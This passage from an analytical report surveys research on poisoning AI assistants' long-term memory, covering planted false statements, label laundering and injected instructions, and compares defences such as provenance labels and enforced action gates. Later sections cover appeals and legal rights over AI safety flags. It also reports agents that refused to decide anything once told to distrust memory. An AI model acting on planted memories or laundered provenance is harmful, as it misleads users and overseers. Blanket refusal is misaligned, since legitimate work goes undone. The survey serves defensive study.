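Probes are also hard to move between models. They did no better than guessing when a simple method was used to match one model's internal numbers to another's. A better method raised the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85. A company would probably have to retrain its probes whenever it changed its model. The main results for adapted attacks cover only the four kinds of instructions, so they don't show how well the scanner or the probes would resist an attacker who knew about them.

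Existing defences against prompt injection did worse. Dash and colleagues tested four on memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to look for injections. It caught 67.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. The other three caught between 23% and 52.3%, and two of those wrongly flagged about half of the harmless inputs. Retraining or adapting three of the defences for memory attacks improved two modestly and made PromptArmor slightly worse.

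Tools such as PromptArmor are designed to find commands, and a planted memory may not contain one. PromptArmor caught 84.4% of attacks with telltale wording or structure, but only 42.5% of those with neither.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found an extreme case of this in a memory system made by the author's own company. The system's filter caught 83% of hidden instructions in a standard test but rejected none of 360 plain false statements, such as a claim in a chat that a user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. These statements made up only about 1.2% of the stored material, but accuracy on the questions they targeted fell from 85% to 30%.

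A filter can't detect that 15 is wrong unless it has the correct number to compare it with. A planted threat is at least as hard to detect, because its wording can be identical to that of a genuine threat.

### A checklist for each memory

Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that checks both the source and the content of each memory. In the strictest version, a model scores each candidate memory on seven points, including its potential for harm, its source and whether anyone could verify it. A second model looks for signs that an injected instruction has misled the first. When the agent retrieves memories, another screen removes any that look unsafe.

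On three of the four models tested, the strict checklist cut the share of attacks that entered memory from nearly all to an average of 15%. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the checklist still admitted 77%. With the retrieval screen added, under 12% of attacks on the three stronger models eventually changed the agent's behaviour, compared with 20% on Llama.

The checklist reduced performance only slightly. For one of the agents, most models' scores on questions about a simulated working week fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Torres and colleagues didn't test the checklist against attackers who knew about it.

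The checklist gives the user's own statements the maximum score for source. That is sensible for an email assistant, but applying the same rule to a safety record would mean placing the most trust in whoever was typing.

### Labels that survive storage

A source label is useful only if it survives when the system rewrites its notes. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Memory Becomes Authority* with 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user made it directly, and in the other it came from a source the user had never endorsed, such as a third-party report.

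One study tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unendorsed claims became memories that seemed to carry more authority than their source justified. The remaining combination saved no unendorsed claims.

When the researchers told the models to keep a particular claim, 55.8% of the unendorsed claims gained false authority. This fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and any endorsement. The models kept about as many of the claims.

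Separate labels worked better still. In a test of the whole process, a model identified the message behind each memory, and software assigned a permission label based on that message's source. The agent took 59 forbidden actions in 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and none with them. It completed 139 legitimate tasks without labels and 140 with them. Zero forbidden actions in 350 cases is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%.

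The system should also set the label permanently when it first writes the memory. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), a design that did this stopped every attack on eight models, including attempts to disguise a memory's origin (laundering), without blocking legitimate actions. Laundering succeeded in 68% of attempts against a defence based on how trustworthy the content looked, and in 47% against one that traced how each memory was derived.

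*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models as office assistants through 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items per model. When the system merged a user's statement with an untrusted note on the same subject, the merged note kept the untrusted label and the earlier expiry date. Careful models then asked users for details they had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate solved this problem.

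Motwani's system deleted untrusted notes after 20 sessions, which limited how long a planted note could remain but also removed true information. Three models always had the details they needed without this defence, but lacked one in 1% to 4% of requests with it.

Labels made planted items much easier to remove. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew the documents that had carried planted items. With labels, none of the planted items that the agents had saved remained, while without labels 67% to 93% did, because the agents' notes didn't record their source documents. Motwani did not measure how many true memories were removed along with the planted items.

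### Giving doubtful notes less weight

A system can keep doubtful notes but give them less weight when it reads them. Karunanidhi's system ranks each memory by adding a score for its similarity to the question and a score for trust in the channel it came through. A trusted memory ranks above an untrusted one, other things being equal, as long as the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than

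(trust weight × trust gap) / similarity weight

With the original settings, the limit was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false statements used the wording of the expected questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32. This was above the limit, so the ranking hardly helped. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight from 0.15 to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight from 0.60 to 0.45, which raised the limit to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 ≈ 0.54. Accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 47.5%.

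The stronger setting can exclude true evidence, which is a serious flaw. Karunanidhi tested it with no false statements and with the true evidence arriving through the untrusted channel. The system retrieved none of that evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. An assistant whose safety record worked this way could fail to retrieve a genuine warning because it arrived in a forwarded email. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited share of what the model reads for untrusted material, so that such material is neither dominant nor excluded, but has not tested this.

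Written warnings are a weaker defence. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested agents that decide whether to grant access to a computer system. Two memory products recorded a tentative remark that someone was an administrator as fact every time. The agents then wrongly granted 72% of requests. An "unverified" tag reduced this to between 28% and 52% with one of the products. An explicit instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but the agents then refused to decide anything themselves, even when the memory was correct.

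Kwon recommends keeping the original tentative wording, but doesn't present this as a defence against attackers, who can simply write a confident lie.

### Controlling what a note can trigger

Software outside the model can block actions based on untrusted notes, regardless of the model's output. Motwani compared this with only showing the model the trust labels on the notes. Without a defence, the share of planted items that led to a wrong action ranged from 2% on Claude Haiku 5.5 to 93% on Llama 4 Maverick. When the models could see the labels, the share was 0% or 1% on four of them, but 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama.

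When the software enforced the labels, no planted item succeeded on five of the models. About 5% succeeded on Llama, always because a simulated user had approved a bad request. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar gate, which relies on the platform's own record of where a memory came from, regardless of how safe the wording sounds.

Enforcement made the assistant less convenient to use. With no attacker present, the share of requests it completed correctly without involving the user fell to 86% on every model, from between 89% and 100%. Each outside fact the assistant needed required one exchange with the user, after which the system treated the fact as trusted.

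This arrangement works because the user wants the memory to be correct, but it would be a poor way to check a safety record. If OpenAI asked a user to confirm having made a threat, a guilty user would deny it, and an impostor still using the account would confirm it.

Independent evidence is a better check. Kwon gave three models a reliable staff directory that contradicted the false memory about Alice, and all three then made every decision correctly. The test doesn't show what happens when the directory is wrong too.

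Xiao tested that problem with agents that checked false warnings against official records. Forging the label on a warning made little difference in document tasks, where the agents stopped 0% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 27% when the labels were truthful. When Xiao altered the official records as well, they stopped 93% to 100% of the time. Stopping was the right response to those records, so this kind of checking depends on the records being accurate.

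The checks also didn't reliably protect against real risks. In publishing tasks that involved confidential material, Gemini leaked in 1 of 7 cases, down from 4, but GPT-5.4 leaked in 3, up from 2. Seven cases are too few to establish either change.

### Applying the defences to safety records

The table shows how far researchers have tested each rule a company might adopt for safety records. In the table, agents' memory counts as personal memory.

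| Design rule | Status | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| The writer ignores instructions in documents | Tested only on personal memory | Yes |
| Labels separate the user's messages from documents and tool results | Tested only on personal memory | Partly; some attacks tried to launder the label |
| Labels separate typed from pasted text within a message | Untested | Not applicable |
| Each note links to its source, so that staff can remove planted items | Tested only on personal memory | No |
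| Each note links to the original conversation, so that reviewers can check it | Untested | Not applicable |
| Notes expire | Tested only on personal memory | No |
| Serious action requires independent corroboration | Tested only on personal memory | No |

OpenAI already uses a separate writer and a limited lifetime for its safety summaries, but has published no test of either against an attacker.

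The distinction between typed and pasted text has not been tested, though it may be the most important one for users. Zhan and colleagues' scheme treats a message from the user as the user's own words, so a threat that someone had received and pasted in would probably be mislabelled from the start. An app could record that the user had pasted the text without asking a model to judge it. But people also paste things they have written themselves, so the record would not show who wrote the text.

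A separate writer needs the same labels, because false claims can still reach it through the assistant's own answers, as they did in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments. If the writer had no power to restrict accounts, a document that misled it could produce a bad note but could not directly close an account.

That separation wouldn't make the note true. Karunanidhi similarly points out that CaMeL, a design that stops untrusted data from taking control of an agent's actions, doesn't deal with false statements that the agent merely believes. A reviewer could likewise believe a false safety note.

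Corroboration has to come from a source the same attacker couldn't easily reach. A relative who separately heard the threat might support the flag, and login records might support an owner's denial, but a model's summary of the conversation doesn't count.

### How a dangerous user could benefit

Users may try to corrupt their own safety records, but defences for personal memory usually assume that the user is honest and the attacker is an outsider. If a company discounts pasted text to protect people who ask for help with threats they have received, a dangerous user can claim that their own threats came from someone else. A rule that discounts messages from shared computers would give dangerous users a similar excuse.

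Filtering by source can also cause problems when nobody is making excuses. Motwani cites a study by Cerruti and colleagues in which it reduced unauthorised actions but also cut legitimate ones from 93% to 53%. *MemPoison* (2026) warns that aggressive filters may block harmless memories because they are unusual. Such filters might also block genuine signs of planned violence, which are unusual too.

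The earlier invented example shows how a company could overlook the harm. After the attack with planted flags, reviewers upheld about 8 true cases, 10 accidental ones and 40 planted ones, so 14% were correct. Suppose the company then dropped every case without firm evidence that the owner wrote the text, and this removed 90% of the planted cases, half of the true ones and none of the accidental ones. About 4 true, 10 accidental and 4 planted cases would remain. The share of correct cases would rise to 22%, but the company would miss four more dangerous people.

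A better rule would keep the doubtful flag and record that its authorship was uncertain. That uncertainty could block an automatic sanction while still allowing a closer look. Any requirement for corroboration needs similar limits, because someone who plans violence alone may leave no evidence outside the chat. Requiring corroboration before a company bans someone or contacts the police would protect many innocent people, but there should be an exception for imminent danger. If corroboration were also required before anyone could read the conversation, the rule would mostly protect dangerous users.

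Researchers could test this conflict with pairs like those Zhan and colleagues used. Both accounts in a pair would contain the same threats, written by the owner in one and by an impostor in the other. A fair score would count how many guilty owners a defence cleared, as well as how many innocent ones. In the hardest pairs, the device and login history would match too, so no defence that relied only on the company's records could tell the two accounts apart.

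## Human review, appeals and the right to correct a record

When a company's records can't show who typed a threat, the account's owner might still know something useful, such as who was staying in the flat at the time. But they can offer that information to dispute the flag only if they find out that the account has been flagged.

### What the companies tell a flagged user

When OpenAI acts against an account, it "may notify" the user of the details and reasons, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). The user can appeal, and the company aims to finish its review within 10 business days, according to its *UK Online Safety Act* page.

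On a help page, OpenAI asks people who appeal to give the dates of any suspected break-in to their account, which lets hacking victims explain themselves. But the page also lists inappropriate account sharing as a reason for closing accounts, so someone who writes that a flatmate often uses their ChatGPT may be admitting to a different violation.

Banned Anthropic users can log in to reach an appeal form, and users can contest a warning by email. They can also download their data, but the company may restrict the download depending on the violation, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A person banned over a threat that someone else typed might therefore be unable to get the conversation that would show when the impostor was using the account.

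Under its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, its AI assistant, Google could keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even if the user deleted them. Google accepts appeals against account closures, but a father who lost his account after photographing his toddler for a nurse remained locked out even after the police cleared him.

All these appeals begin with a sanction or a warning, so they offer little to a user when a false note in their record has only made the assistant more guarded. Anthropic can keep a safety score for up to seven years, but its appeals page describes no way to contest one.

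Users may not hear about a police referral either. OpenAI promises in its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) to tell users before it gives their data to a government that has demanded it, unless the law forbids telling them. OpenAI can withhold the notice in an emergency, or when someone who has broken into the account might read it. The policy covers only government demands, and OpenAI's description of the referrals it makes on its own initiative contains no similar promise.

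On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake and restored them within three hours, according to a copy of its status notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user named rvarella reports receiving a ban email that day and appealing. By rvarella's telling, an automated reply rejected the appeal, and OpenAI's support staff then confirmed that a review had upheld the ban, declined to explain further and closed the thread. The ban may have been correct, but rvarella, who denied the accusation in the email, could not answer it without knowing which messages had led to it.

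### How often appeals succeed

Appeals to Anthropic succeeded about three times as often in early 2026 as in late 2025, when Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans. The table also includes late-2024 figures from Anthropic (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
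| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Each period had about one appeal for every 29 bans. The rise in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned nearly eight times as many accounts, or that its reviewers became more lenient.

If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistaken bans in early 2026. The true number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But reviewers may have rejected some valid appeals, likely including some from victims of a convincing impostor.

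OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no worldwide count of bans or appeals, but the company publishes EU complaint data in separate spreadsheets. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the data count some warnings as suspensions, so the suspension count overstates how many people lost access.

Large online platforms reverse far more of their decisions. In *DSA appeals do they work*, a blog post based on the platforms' own reports, Kieran Maynard calculates that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025, or 39.1%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't disclose the outcomes. These rates aren't a good guide to AI safety flags, because a reviewer can check a removed video against the rules again but can't tell who typed a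 threat by rereading it.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on how online services moderate content, gives users several rights that a wrongly flagged person would want. Which rights apply depends on the type of service. A *hosting service* stores information at its users' request, and an *online platform* is a hosting service that also makes that information public. The table summarises the relevant articles, using the text published by the Council of the European Union.

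| Article | What the company must do | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give reasons for a restriction, including the facts, any use of automation and how to challenge it | Hosting services |
| 18 | Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Hosting services |
| 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automated means alone | Online platforms |
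| 21 | Engage with an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding | Online platforms |
| 23 | After a warning, stop processing complaints for a time from people who often make manifestly unfounded ones | Online platforms |

Article 17 would require the company to tell a banned user whether it had acted on a complaint or on its own investigation. It covers account suspensions and probably the account pauses OpenAI has planned. But it applies only to restrictions, so a company could store a false safety note without giving reasons.

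Article 23 applies to people who frequently file manifestly unfounded complaints, so it offers little protection against a personal grudge. A former partner who files one plausible false complaint meets neither condition, and an impostor who types threats into someone else's account hasn't filed a complaint. The article should work better against people who repeatedly join in mass reporting.

If ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, its European users have a right to reasons for a ban. But Article 18 would also require OpenAI to report users to the authorities on "suspicion", whereas its own policy is to report an imminent and credible risk. OpenAI may therefore have to report people on weaker evidence, which could leave innocent users worse off.

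Companies don't always comply with these rules. KPMG, an accounting firm, reviewed independent audits of the largest services and found that auditors gave negative opinions most often on content-moderation duties, especially those covering complaints, trusted flaggers and misuse.

### Whether the DSA covers conversations with an assistant

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature averaged 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. By January 2027, OpenAI must start to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to fundamental rights and mental well-being.

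These extra duties don't include the complaint rights in Articles 20 and 21, which apply to online platforms. The Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, though Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that this designation leaves ChatGPT's conversations largely uncovered. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) are less sure. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, they argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment, though this would still give individual users no new right to complain.

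The argument for stronger rights depends on what ChatGPT stores. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it keeps users' prompts and users expect to be able to return to them. They also class public custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and share, as an online platform. They cite Hacker and colleagues, who object that the model, not the user, produces the text. That objection seems weaker for safety flags, which often concern what the user typed.

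OpenAI's 2025 report covers ordinary ChatGPT and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, whereas Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law. A European banned from either service therefore has a reasonable argument for a statement of reasons, but a weaker one for an independent review of a private chat.

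### Access and correction under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies regardless of whether an assistant is a search engine or a platform. Article 15 lets people request a copy of their personal data and, if the data came from somebody else, any available information about the source. A company normally has a month to reply. A safety note about an identifiable user should count as personal data, so an Article 15 request may be the best way for users to find a note that hasn't led to a ban.

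A user's right to a copy of their data has limits. The copy must not harm other people's rights, a limit that might protect a relative who reported the user. EU countries can also restrict access to protect criminal investigations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's appeals pages don't list safety notes or scores among the data a user can obtain.

Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data and fill in incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement. The screenwriter from earlier could use this to add that the abduction was film dialogue. Someone whose flatmate typed a threat has a harder case, since the company has only their word that they didn't write it. The company might at least record their denial, so that a later reader would know about the dispute.

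### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. National Law Review lists consent and necessity for a contract among the exceptions. A ban from a chatbot could have a significant effect on someone who relies on it for work, but might not on someone who uses it for recipes.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a man was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. He asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score and wanted the data erased. SCHUFA argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about him.

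The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the German court still had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

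The comparison with AI flags is clear. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection authority discussed its effect on AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. The ruling would probably apply if an AI company sold danger scores to landlords who rejected tenants because of them.

It is less clear that the ruling covers a referral to the police, who aren't deciding on a contract. OpenAI also has people review flags before it refers anyone, so it could argue that people make the decisions. That will be hard to argue if the reviewers approve nearly everything the classifier flags.

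### Disputes over credit reports

American credit agencies have long dealt with files that a stranger can corrupt, because an identity thief who borrows money leaves the unpaid debt on the victim's record. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that turns down an applicant because of a credit report must tell the applicant and name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then dispute an entry with the agency, which usually has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify.

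Victims of identity theft have a faster remedy. Once they send proof of identity, an official identity theft report and a list of the false entries, the agency has four business days to block those entries. It can lift the block if it finds that the person misrepresented the facts. Some borrowers falsely claim identity theft to get rid of real debts, a practice known as credit washing.

For its 2012 *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act*, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their credit reports from the three national agencies for errors. Of the participants, 26% identified at least one error that might affect their credit score, and 21% got a correction after filing a dispute. The score changed for 13%, and for about 5% it rose enough that they might pay less for a loan.

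Many of these errors were honest mistakes, so the study can't show how often thieves corrupt a file. It also didn't measure the error rate in AI safety records, but an AI company could use its method. The company could show some volunteers their safety notes, help them dispute any errors and publish how many it corrected. Few people planning violence would volunteer, so such a study would reveal little to them and would miss most of the hardest cases.

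Companies should be careful about copying the credit-reporting rule that unverified entries must be deleted. A lender can often produce a signed application or show where the money went. An AI company usually can't prove who typed a threat, so the same rule would erase many records of genuine threats. The fast block is a better model. If an account's owner reports an impostor and gives some evidence, the company could suspend any sanctions while it investigates, unless someone appears to be in immediate danger.

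### How reliable human reviewers are

Human reviewers correct many accidental errors, but they can also defer to the system they are meant to check. Psychologists call this deference *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

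The effect isn't always so large. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, combined several earlier studies, mostly from medicine, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Neither paper studied people who review threats. Those reviewers have another reason to agree with a flag, because dismissing a real threat could lead to deaths.

An appeal adds a different problem, which is whether to believe the owner's denial. People are surprisingly bad at this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 participants, who had no special aids and were right 54% of the time on average. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. In the terms of Bayes' rule, a reviewer who finds a denial believable has evidence with a likelihood ratio of only

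0.61 / 0.53 ≈ 1.15

Appeals staff should look for facts they can check, such as proof that the account owner was on a flight when a threat was typed.

A second review helps only if it is independent of the first. In the invented example from earlier, reviewers upheld about 8 true cases, 10 accidental ones and 40 planted ones, so 14% of the upheld cases were correct. If a second team reviews those cases with the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first team's, it upholds about 7 true cases, 20 planted ones and almost no accidental ones, so 27% are correct. If the second team always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 14%.

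The real result would probably be closer to 14% for planted threats, because text that convinced one reviewer is likely to convince another. OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", but doesn't say whether the new reviewer sees the old verdict first. Hiding both the verdict and the classifier's score until the reviewer has formed an opinion would be an easy improvement.

### The dispute over disclosure

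Companies have good reasons to keep some flags secret. A person who is planning an attack might destroy evidence, move to another service or act sooner if they learn that someone has noticed. Explaining a flag in detail would also help people who test a filter by trial and error. If an impostor still has access to the account, they may be the one who reads a notice about the flag.

Keeping the reason for a ban secret is much harder on innocent users than on guilty ones. Someone who typed a threat can guess why he was banned, but someone whose flatmate typed it has no idea. Showing a banned user the messages behind the ban therefore tells most offenders very little, provided that the company doesn't reveal the score, the detection method or any other accounts it has linked. This argument doesn't apply to a note that has led to no visible sanction, because notifying the user would reveal that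 the company is watching.

Delayed notice is a reasonable compromise for police referrals. OpenAI already uses it for government demands, telling users once a secrecy order expires. It could likewise tell users about a referral once the police no longer object. Until then, an innocent person would still face the consequences of the error, possibly including a visit from armed officers. Without a firm deadline, the delay could also become permanent.

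An outsider could also check the record on the user's behalf. Under EU law, when the police refuse someone access to their personal data, that person can ask the data protection authority to check whether the police are handling it lawfully. The authority can confirm that it has made the necessary checks without revealing what it found. A similar scheme for AI safety notes could correct some errors without alerting dangerous users.

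Appeals Centre Europe, which independently reviews social media disputes, had made more than 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025, and over three-quarters went against the platform (*Transparency Report*, 2025). This share can't be taken as the platforms' overall error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to seek a review. The Centre has also had trouble getting evidence. Google-owned YouTube told Courthouse News that it wouldn't share user data without an agreement that protected privacy. AI companies would have a stronger case for the same objection, because private conversations with an assistant are usually more sensitive than public videos. Users who ask for a review could consent to share their own chats, but this is difficult to arrange if they don't know that a note exists.

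An outside reviewer could find that a note had lost its context or that the company had ignored its own rules. But they would have the same records as the company's staff, so to learn who was in the flat that weekend, they would have to ask the owner.
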